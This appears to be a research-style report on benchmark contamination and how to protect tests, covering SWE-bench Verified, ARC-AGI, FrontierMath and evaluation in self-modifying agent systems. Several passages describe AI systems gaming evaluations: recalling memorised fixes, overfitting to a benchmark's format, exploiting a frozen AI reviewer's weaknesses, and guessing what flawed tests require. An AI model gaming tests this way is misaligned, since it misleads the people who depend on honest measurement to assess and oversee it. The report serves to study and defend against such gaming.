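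OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). The tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. The tests for another 18.8% checked for features outside the description. In one case, the original change had fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one. The other flawed tasks, 5.1% of those audited, had different problems.

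These flaws increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A programmer who has only the description can't know that a function must be called get_annotation, but a model that has memorized the original fix may supply the name, and so can outscore a better programmer on such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced that parameter.

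In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to do the same. For the time being, it recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. OpenAI's probes found some contamination there too, but no model could reproduce a complete fix.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, after the audit. It failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. Either many of those tasks were more solvable than the engineers thought, or the model had information that the descriptions left out.

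Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it still runs 484 of the tasks. It had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors. The 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed make up 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3.

The tests can also make the opposite mistake and accept poor work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review solutions that had passed. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's software projects, which account for 95 of the 500 tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that many of these solutions would not be merged into the projects' main code. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.)

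### What this does to self-improvement results

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main result, a rise from 20% to 50%, comes from SWE-bench Verified, which Peng and colleagues were still using in October 2026. Contamination affects such gains less than it affects the scores themselves, at least when the model's weights stay fixed, because every version of the agent then uses the same model with the same memorized answers.

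Suppose that the model has memorised a share m of the tasks. A version of the agent solves a fraction r of the memorised tasks and a fraction q of the others, so its score is

S = m·r + (1 − m)·q

If two versions use the model's memory equally well, r is the same for both, and the measured gain between them is (1 − m) times the gain in q, which is slightly too small. For example, if the model had memorised 10% of the tasks and every version solved all of those, a rise in the score from 20% to 50% would mean q had risen from 11% to 44%, a gain of 33 points rather than 30.

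The result is different if a change to the harness makes recall easier. If the starting agent could use none of the memorised fixes and the final agent could use all of them, 10 of the 30 points would come from memory, and q would have risen only from 22% to 44%. A harness could openly aid recall by prompting the model to remember how the project's developers fixed the bug.

A real improvement to an agent can also raise its score by helping it use fixes its model has memorised. An agent with a clumsy file editor may fail to apply a memorised fix, and one that makes several attempts has more chances to reproduce it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements included better file editing and choosing the best of several attempts, so some of its gain may come from making better use of memorised fixes. Its agent also improved on Polyglot, which was not used to select it, so memorised SWE-bench fixes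 are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The Meta-Agent Challenge shows how much a harness can affect scores when the model is the same. All the agents built for its SWE-bench tasks used Claude Haiku 4.5, yet their average scores ranged from 0.4% to 61%, depending on which AI system had built them. The model had memorised the same material in every case, so that material can't explain the range by itself, though how well each harness drew on it might explain some of the range.

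Researchers could check for this by measuring the gain separately on tasks whose fixes the model can recite and on tasks whose fixes it can't. If the gain is much larger on the first group, memorization probably explains part of it.

The argument is weaker when a system changes its weights, because training can make it memorize new answers. The limits that Peng and colleagues set on data and internet access reduce this risk, but training can also help a model use what it learned in pretraining. Their starting model had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so part of its gain of about 21 points could come from fixes it had seen but couldn't yet use. The comparison with the human-trained version, which scored slightly higher, is more reliable because that version comes from the same model family and probably saw much the same text in pretraining.

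Flawed tests can distort selection too. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, the process will favour a version that happens to supply it. This risk is greater when the model that proposes changes can see the private tests, as o1 could in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Such tasks could not explain most of a rise from 20% to 50%. But a rise from 80% to 85% is only 25 tasks, and a new version could gain all of them from the 82 flawed ones by getting better at guessing what their tests require.

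## How are benchmarks protected from contamination over the years?

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of coding ability for about 18 months before OpenAI stopped using it because it was contaminated. Anyone could download its tasks from the first day, so contamination was always likely. A benchmark's owner can delay contamination by keeping the tasks secret, replacing them regularly or limiting how often people can run the test. The answers to a benchmark that never changes tend to leak, but replacing the tasks means scores can no longer be compared from year to year.

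### Private tests that the owner scores

The ARC-AGI benchmarks come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on solving its puzzles by evolving programs. ARC Prize separates the sets by who can see them.

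| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and development |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and the companies whose servers run the tested models | Official scores for commercial models, and standings during a competition |
| Private | A few trusted people | Final competition scores |

Competitors never see the tasks in the private set. They submit a program, which has 12 hours to attempt all 120 tasks on an isolated machine with either CPUs or four L4 GPUs. The machine has no internet connection, so the program can't send the tasks anywhere.

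This is about as secure as a test can be, but it excludes the largest commercial models because their developers don't hand over the weights. In 2025 the most secure set therefore measured only much weaker systems, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, a small program that ran offline, reached 91.25%. The best commercial model has scored 95.8% on the semi-private set. The winner came fairly close to that offline, so a high score on ARC-AGI-2 evidently doesn't require leaked tasks, which is mildly reassuring about the semi-private set too.

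Outsiders can't inspect a private test, so they have to trust its owner. ARC Prize's donors include AI companies. The foundation publicly names its donors, gives them no access to the hidden tasks, and has a panel of three academics review its methods, though not each result.

### When the test runs on a company's servers

To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send each task to a computer that another company controls. That company could log the task, and the log could later end up in training data, which is why ARC Prize calls the set semi-private. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 38 results from 14 developers between 9 June and 20 November 2026 alone, so the tasks have been sent out many times.

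The main safeguard is a zero data retention agreement, under which the model's provider promises not to keep the prompts or the model's answers. ARC Prize requires one from every provider it tests. It also switches off web search, because a model that searches for help with a puzzle may send part of the puzzle to a search engine. ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time.

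These agreements can conflict with safety monitoring. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 for at least 30 days, because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on the model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The obstacle was evidently temporary, because ARC Prize's results page now includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page describes two ways around the conflict. Eligible customers can have zero retention for a limited time, and from autumn 2026 Anthropic is phasing in an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

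The agreement can also alter the system being tested. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% in the official semi-private test. Land attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's zero-retention mode, which disables tool calling, and part to failures in OpenAI's service during the official run.

A promise to delete data is hard for an outsider to verify. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, which could in principle hide the tasks from the company and the model's weights from the tester. ARC Prize relies instead on its agreements and on releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

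ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. People can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. The gap also narrows when both scores approach 100%, as they now have. ARC Prize accepts a new score for a solver submitted by the public only if the public and semi-private scores are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points on ARC-AGI-3.

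The 3-point limit looks too strict for sets of this size. If a system's true success rate is 75%, its scores on two random sets of 120 tasks will differ by more than 3 points over half the time. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce the variation, but a small gap is still weak evidence that nothing has leaked. Land's gap of 3.2 points would slightly exceed the limit.

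### Sharing part of the test with a sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI produced it with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms for the 300 core problems. OpenAI owns them and can see their statements and solutions, except for 50 holdout problems, for which it receives only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with other developers.

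Epoch AI said in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI has said that it should have been more open with them.

The holdout lets Epoch AI check whether an OpenAI model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions the company has than on the other 50. If it does, and rival models don't, that suggests contamination. But for a model that solves about half of the problems, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so only a gap of 15 points or so would be convincing.

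Withholding solutions also protects a benchmark less as models improve. In early 2025, a company that had only the statement of a FrontierMath problem would have needed a specialist to solve it. The best models now solve nearly all of the problems, so a company could generate the missing solutions and train on them. The same risk applies to any private test run on a company's servers, because the company receives the questions.

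Another drawback of secrecy is that few people can spot mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public.

### Training for a test that nobody has seen

A developer can prepare for a benchmark's hidden tasks without seeing them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could use a proposer-solver loop, in which a model writes and solves tasks in the style of one benchmark. This can produce millions of practice tasks, some of which will closely resemble the hidden ones.

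The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps unintentionally. Its evidence includes reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the test prompt mentions neither the benchmark's name nor the colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the benchmark does. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but much weaker evidence that it was trained on mass-produced practice tasks, since the public tasks would have been enough to teach it the colours.

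ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system handles tasks unlike those it has met before, and after heavy practice of this kind, a system's score no longer measures that fairly. Such practice isn't exactly cheating, though, and the system may learn something useful from it.

A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with small games without instructions. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it in July 2026, about two weeks after GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Anthropic had developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Claude Opus 5 was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. That result is consistent with Anthropic having trained for ARC-AGI-3's format, but the two benchmarks may measure different skills.

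ARC Prize usually tests a commercial service only if it earns more than $10 million a month, because it reasons that a company with many customers has an incentive to build a generally capable model. This rule may discourage crude overfitting by small firms, but large firms advertise their ARC scores, which also gives them an incentive to overfit.

The foundation's stronger remedy is to make the private tasks unlike anything public. To test whether their games were novel, its designers checked whether a single program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. But a dissimilar private set also makes public scores less predictive of private ones, so comparing the two becomes a poorer test for leaks.

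Results on public tasks need even more caution. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves. They treat the result as evidence only that the public set is saturated.

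### Encryption, canary strings and licences

Some benchmark owners publish their tasks but try to keep them out of training data by encrypting the answers, adding canary strings or choosing a licence that forbids training. All three methods take almost no effort and still let outsiders check the tasks.

Canary strings, licences and encryption protect mainly against accidental contamination. A developer can ignore a canary string or a licence, and Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answers. Licences are also hard to enforce because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. The public part of SWE-bench Pro uses projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms, in the hope that AI companies will avoid training on such code. OpenAI's probes still found some contamination there.

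### Tasks that are newer than the system

A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so an evaluator can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ends. LiveBench covers several subjects, with questions drawn from sources such as recent competitions, research papers and news. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live automatically collect recent bug reports and fixes from public software projects.

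Regularly adding new tasks takes constant work and leaves less room for careful checking. OpenAI found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified even though three developers had reviewed each task, and a benchmark that adds tasks automatically every few weeks is unlikely to be able to check them more thoroughly. The newest tasks are also few, so scores on them are noisier.

New tasks may not be difficult, either. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.8% on LiveCodeBench in June 2026, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Contest problems often reuse familiar techniques, so a new problem can be easy for a model trained on thousands of older ones.

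The date filter also works less well for a self-modifying system, because a system that retrains itself or browses the web has no fixed date after which everything is new to it. The evaluator has to freeze a version of the system, collect tasks whose solutions appear after the freeze, and cut off internet access during the test.

DeepSWE avoids the problem of public fixes by using software tasks that its maker, Datacurve, wrote from scratch. It has 113 tasks across 91 active projects and five programming languages. Datacurve never submits its solutions to the real projects, so a solution can't turn up in a project's history as it could with SWE-bench. Epoch AI explains that agents work without internet access and that a hand-written program checks what the finished software does rather than how the agent wrote it. Checking behavior also reduces the risk that tests will require a function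 name that the task never mentioned.

Writing such tasks takes skilled people a long time. The protection also weakens after publication. DeepSWE has an open licence, so anyone can copy its tasks and discuss them online, and future models may train on those copies.

It takes less work to rewrite existing tasks, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem or the names in a program. A model then can't succeed by reproducing the old answer, but it may still have memorized the method. This matters more if finding the method was the hard part of the task.

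The protection that takes the least work over the long run is a program that generates a new task whenever someone needs one, as many of the games in SelfImprove-Bench do. No stored answer can leak because each task is new. But a generator covers only the kinds of task its author thought of, and a system that obtains the generator, or works out how to imitate it, can practise without limit. A high score then shows little more than mastery of that family of tasks.

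### Limiting the number of attempts

Repeated testing gradually makes even a secret benchmark less reliable, because each score reveals a little about the tasks. Limiting each competitor to a few attempts helps less when there are many competitors, because the total number of attempts can still be large. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the ARC Prize competition, or about 10 each. In 2026, the two ARC Prize competitions received 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams.

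To limit contamination, ARC Prize splits its hidden tasks into a semi-private set and a private set. Competitors see their semi-private scores during the competition, but the private scores decide the winners. Thousands of attempts may make the semi-private set less reliable, but competitors learn nothing about the private set until the end. They must also publish their code before they see their private scores, a rule that ARC Prize kept for 2026. The rule is meant to spread ideas, but it also prevents anyone from using the private scores to choose between versions.

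The earlier arrangement, for ARC-AGI-1, was less careful. ARC Prize wrote at the end of 2024 that the private set had only 100 tasks and had not changed since 2019. By then, the benchmark had been used in four competitions.

For commercial models, ARC Prize makes a single run instead of averaging several, and tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool. This limits the tests' exposure but makes each score depend more on luck. ARC Prize also sets a spending limit of $10,000 per run, but Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded it on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a cost of $26,000 for a later run.

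### Linking an old version to a new one

A system may score lower on a new version of a benchmark because the tasks are harder or because it can no longer rely on memorised answers. Evaluators can measure how much each contributes by using tasks that appear in both versions, as long as those tasks have stayed secret.

Suppose that the owner of a benchmark wrote 250 tasks, chose 50 at random to keep secret, and published the other 200. Some years later, the owner writes 200 new tasks and combines them with the 50 secret ones to make a new version. A system then attempts all three groups:

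| Group | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, published | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| Old tasks, kept secret | 33 of 50 | 66% |
| New tasks | 120 of 200 | 60% |

The score falls by 10 points, from 70% on the published tasks to 60% on the new ones. Since the owner chose the secret tasks at random, they should be about as hard as the published ones, and the system can't have memorised them. The 4-point drop from the published tasks to the secret ones is therefore an estimate of what memorisation added. The other 6 points, from 66% on the secret tasks to 60% on the new ones, reflect harder tasks.

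With groups this small, each estimate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 4 points could easily be luck. Reducing the error to 2 points would take roughly 1,100 tasks in each group. Every test also exposes the shared tasks again, so the owner needs to replace some of them each time and keep enough of the rest to compare scores across versions.

Subtracting percentages is also too simple when systems differ greatly in ability. Designers of school examinations often use the Rasch model instead, which gives each test taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty z. The probability of success is

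p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

If the new tasks are harder by one unit of z, a system that solved 50% of the old tasks will solve 27% of the new ones, a drop of 23 points, while a system that solved 90% will solve 77%, a drop of only 13. If the two versions share some tasks, the analyst can use those tasks to put the difficulties of both versions on one scale, and then compare abilities rather than percentages.

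This requires results for each task from many systems, which owners don't always publish. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page provides 36,289 such results from 68 systems. The lab fitted a version of the Rasch model to most of the data and tested it on the rest. Given a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, the model assigned the higher probability to the success about 84% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful, although a single ability score clearly doesn't capture everything about a coding agent.

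Scores on the old and new versions of FrontierMath could be linked through the problems they share. The original version had 350 problems, and the 2026 update corrected or removed 147, leaving 203 common to both. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page keeps the earlier version as a separate benchmark, which at least prevents people from plotting old and new scores on the same line by mistake.

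An alternative is to run old systems on the new tasks. ARC Prize did this in 2024 when it created a semi-private set for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives these scores, among others:

| System | Public tasks | New semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's solver | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 competition | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
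| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |

No single correction fits all four. The 2020 winner lost more than half of its score, while Greenblatt's solver lost nothing. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations, which probably suited the public tasks better than others. It had scored about 20% on the original private set, so by that measure the new set was about as hard as that one. A link based only on this program's public score would have made the new set look much harder than it was.

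Human test takers can also link versions of a benchmark, since people don't improve much from one year to the next. An ARC-AGI-1 task takes a person about 30 seconds on average, and an ARC-AGI-2 task takes about 300 seconds. Measuring this for ARC-AGI-2 took more than 400 participants.

### What happens to the old scores

Even if the tasks stay the same, a change in how the test runs can make scores incomparable. After testing Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize changed the standard prompt. It decided not to retest six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness matters even more than the prompt. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on the same benchmark with the standard harness, and 100% with one that uses OpenAI's own method of carrying the model's reasoning forward.

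An archive of self-modifying agents makes retesting easier because the old versions can still be run. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues retested archived agents in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. When a better AI judge replaces an old one, the system erases all the old judge's scores and has the new judge reassess some of the earlier agents. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, the new judge hardly affected the ranking. The system uses a fixed set of real examples with known answers to decide whether a new judge is better, so that part of the evaluation stays the same.

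Retesting every agent after each change would quickly require a lot of testing. If a run produces 100 agents and retests all existing ones each time it adds another, it makes about 5,000 retests. Iacob and colleagues allow changes only at checkpoints that grow further apart, such as after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 agents. Even retesting every existing agent at each of these checkpoints takes only 127 retests.

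### Comparing the protections

| Protection | What it stops | Main cost | Who must be trusted | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks, run offline by the owner | Copying tasks or looking up answers | Excludes models whose developers keep the weights | The owner | Years, if few scores come back |
| Private tasks, run on a company's servers | Public leaks | Contracts, and sometimes disabled features | The owner and every company tested | Perhaps a year or two |
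| Partial holdout | Hidden use of the shared solutions, if the effect is large | Fewer tasks for each comparison | The owner and the sponsor | Until the sponsor can solve the holdout |
| Encryption, canary strings and licences | Accidental training on the tasks | Very little | Developers, and anyone who copies the tasks | Until someone posts a readable copy |
| Tasks newer than the model | Memorisation from training | Constant collection and weaker checking | Whoever states the training dates | Until the next round of training |
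| Tasks written from scratch | Recall of existing solutions | Many hours of skilled work | The authors | Until publication, or longer if they stay private |
| Rewritten tasks | Reciting old answers | Checking that each new version is correct | The authors | Until the new versions spread |
| Tasks generated by a program | Memorisation of particular answers | A narrow range of tasks | The generator's author | Until systems master the pattern |
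| Limits on attempts | Learning from repeated scores | Slower feedback and noisier results | Whoever counts the attempts | Depends on the number of competitors |

The lifetimes are rough judgments. They describe the protection, and a benchmark can become too easy much sooner.

### Protecting a test from a system that browses for months

Canary strings and encryption are too weak to protect a benchmark from a coding system that modifies itself over a six-month run and can search the web throughout. Tasks that are new when the run begins will also be at least six months old by the time it ends.

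Private tasks written from scratch suit this case best. Their authors can write them all before the run and divide them randomly into batches that are about equally hard and share no tasks. At each checkpoint, the evaluator copies the current version to an isolated machine and tests both it and the starting version on an unused batch. Because both attempt the same tasks, the difference between their scores is a fair measure of progress even if one batch is harder than another.

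The evaluator should then delete the tested copy along with its logs and notes, because a copy that returned to the run with its memory intact would bring the test tasks with it. The evaluator must also keep the scores out of the run, or the process will begin selecting for high scores.

If the system depends on a commercial model, the tasks still have to pass through the provider's servers. The evaluator then needs a zero-retention agreement and should treat each batch of tasks as used up after one test. If the benchmark tests browsing, a stored collection of web pages is safer than the live web, where a search query could reveal the task.

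Most of the expense is in writing the tasks. Monthly tests with 300 new tasks each would need 1,800 tasks over six months, about 16 times as many as DeepSWE has. Most projects would do better to test only at the start, middle and end, with enough tasks each time to detect the gain they care about.

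## Should the benchmark stay fixed while the system improves?

A benchmark that never leaks can still stop being useful if systems get too good for it. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. The technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version in September 2026 and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had corrected faulty problems in the meantime, but the corrections can't explain a rise of more than 90 points.

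People can write harder problems, as the previous section described, but not in time for a self-modifying system in the middle of a run.

### When every version passes

Choosing between versions by their scores starts to fail well before the scores reach 100%. Suppose a test has 50 independent tasks and a new version of a system fails half as often as the old one. If the failure rate drops from 40% to 20%, the new version will outscore the old one about 98% of the time. If it drops from 2% to 1%, the new version will outscore the old one only 47% of the time. The two will tie 35% of the time, and the old version will score higher the other 18%.

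In a July 2026 blog post about the Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob and colleagues argue that a fixed test limits improvement, because a process that keeps higher-scoring versions can't identify better ones once scores reach the maximum. They add that the choice of test determines what counts as better. Of two coding benchmarks built in 2026 to separate the leading models, DeepSWE favoured GPT-5.5, while FrontierCode, which measures whether a project could merge the code, favoured Claude.

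In one experiment, an AI writer produced research papers and a fixed AI reviewer decided which to accept. By the end of the run, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so the writer could learn nothing more from its decisions. The papers were probably not all good, since the same reviewer agreed with real conference decisions only 78% of the time.

The plateaus in DGM-Hyperagents, which its designers partly attribute to the fixed tasks and scoring, are weaker evidence that a fixed benchmark limits improvement. Its best paper-review agents still misjudged more than a quarter of unseen papers, so they had room to improve on the existing benchmark. The frozen language model or inconsistent conference decisions could equally have caused the plateaus. In the November 2026 revision of *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish unbounded or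 self-accelerating improvement.

### Judging a version by its descendants

A fixed benchmark can also mislead the search while scores are still well below the maximum. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that a good agent will have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) reports a test of that assumption, which compared the score used to choose each agent with the best score among its descendants. With agents weighted by the number of tests they had taken, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. An edit that improves an agent's logging, for example, may fix no bugs immediately but still lead to better edits later.

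Their remedy is to score whole lineages. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, and its score is

passes in the clade / (passes in the clade + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 24 and 21. Agent B passes 24, but its children pass 33 and 36. A search that ranks agents by their individual scores would put A above B. The clade scores are 75/180 (42%) for A and 93/180 (52%) for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to build on B.

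Clade scores correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 and 0.63. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant so that the prediction wouldn't include the answer. The advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller when every agent had equal weight (0.51 against 0.41), so some of it may come from having more test results per lineage.

The system also separates creating agents from testing them. It creates a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents it already has, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests it would have about 55 agents. Otherwise, it gives one more task to an existing agent, with odds that favour agents that have done well, so agents that do badly use up few tests.

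Starting from 40% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's saving in processor time is more convincing. For the same number of tests, it used 517 hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that had no influence on the run, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so most of the improvement carried over to new tasks.

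This is a better way to interpret scores on a fixed benchmark, but it doesn't raise the maximum score. Once every agent passes every task, every lineage also has the same score.

### Replacing the judge at checkpoints

The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps the lineage scores and lets the judge change. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis of 1973, in which species have to keep adapting because their rivals do. Each entry in its archive is a folder of code for several roles, such as a writer that produces papers, a reviewer that judges them, and a meta agent that edits the whole folder. The search works as follows:

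1. The system freezes the current reviewer. Until the next checkpoint, a period called an epoch, the same reviewer judges every paper.
2. At the checkpoint, the system compares this reviewer with challengers that the search has produced. It tests them on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers, these are real papers with their conference decisions.
3. The reviewer with the highest lower confidence bound takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
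4. If the reviewer changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and recalculates the lineage scores. It keeps results that didn't involve the reviewer, such as software tests.

The confidence bound makes it harder for a challenger to replace the current reviewer on a short lucky streak. If a reviewer has judged s anchor examples correctly and f incorrectly, its bound is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which describes the plausible values of its true accuracy. A challenger with 9 right out of 10 has a bound of 0.64, so it doesn't replace a current reviewer with 40 right out of 50, which has a higher bound of 0.69 despite its lower raw accuracy.

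The July post describes this rule as promoting a challenger only when the researchers are fairly sure that it is better. The rule in the October revision of the paper is looser, because it compares the two lower bounds without testing whether the difference between the candidates is significant. A challenger with 41 right out of 50 would therefore replace an incumbent with 40. In the DeepSWE run, the reviewer changed 11 times, but only eight different reviewers held the position, so at least four of the changes brought back a reviewer that the system had already replaced. This suggests that the comparisons were noisy.

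Freezing the reviewer within each epoch matters because the search pools results over time. If the reviewer changed after every paper, an agent's pass rate would mix decisions made under different standards, and it would be unclear what the rate measured. With the reviewer frozen, the search within an epoch is an ordinary one with a fixed target.

The checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, to limit the retesting described in the previous section. A checkpoint after c evaluations affects at most c scores, so the total over a run of B evaluations is at most

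1 + 2 + 4 + … + B < 2B

With a checkpoint every h evaluations, the total number of repeated scores would grow in proportion to B²/h, where B is the evaluation budget. The main runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations. At that budget, a checkpoint every 100 evaluations could require about 750,000 repeated scores, while a checkpoint each time the evaluation count doubles requires at most 16,383.

Doubling also gives the later judges, which should be better, more time to guide the search. But a bad judge can stay in place for a long time. If the writer finds a weakness in the reviewer just after evaluation 4,096, it can exploit that weakness until evaluation 8,192.

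### Results on coding

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with one that uses the same kind of editable code and lineage search but never changes its judge. Their main coding result comes from DeepSWE and appears in the October revision but not in the July post. A software test determines whether each patch works, and the AI reviewer also assesses it. On held-out tasks at low reasoning effort, the evolved coder passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the fixed-judge system and 68.8% for the same model in a simple standard harness.

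The held-out set has only 28 tasks. One coder passed 23 and the other passed 21. At high effort, they passed 24 and 23. The same coder scored higher at every effort level, but each comparison reuses the same tasks.

A better judge probably didn't cause the improvement either. The table shows how often the first six replacement reviewers and the final one accepted patches during the search.

| Reviewer | Accepted working patches | Accepted failing patches |
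|---|---|---|
| First six replacements | 89% to 100% | 82% to 100% |
| Final reviewer | 35% | 21% |

The first six reviewers accepted nearly everything and, according to Iacob and colleagues, gave the search almost no signal. The winning coder appeared after the third of the 11 changes, before the final reviewer took over, so the verdicts can hardly have guided the search to it. Even the final reviewer rejected most of the working patches. The reviewers' comments may still have helped, because the coder could use them when revising a patch, and one edit in its lineage added an instruction to treat them as fallible.

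On Polyglot, the evolved coder passed 71.7% of 166 held-out tasks and the fixed-judge coder 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. The July post emphasised efficiency, with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the best earlier method. The search had no such advantage on DeepSWE, where it used 587 million tokens to find its best coder, compared with 429 million for the fixed-judge search.

### Results on papers and proofs

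The argument for a changing judge is stronger where no software test exists. People can label existing papers as accepted or rejected, but a fixed answer key can't include a paper that an AI has just written. A reviewer trained on the labeled papers can attempt to grade the new one.

Each writer in the table produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged them all.

| Reviewer | Fixed-judge writer | Evolved writer, similar budget | Best evolved writer |
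|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| DGM-Hyperagents' reviewer | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Fixed-judge system's reviewer | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine's reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The averages are 1.78 and 1.86 times the fixed-judge writer's. The best writer needed about five times as many search tokens as the fixed-judge writer, for little further gain. One of the four reviewers came from the same system as the evolved writers, but without it the ratios are still about 1.64 and 1.70. The advantage also appears with reviewers that had no part in training the writers, which is good evidence that it isn't specific to one judge.

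The experiment shows that the writers became better at satisfying AI reviewers, but it doesn't show that their papers are good. One reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so the panel hardly agrees on what a good paper is. The AI reviewers may also share weaknesses, and no human reviewed any of the papers.

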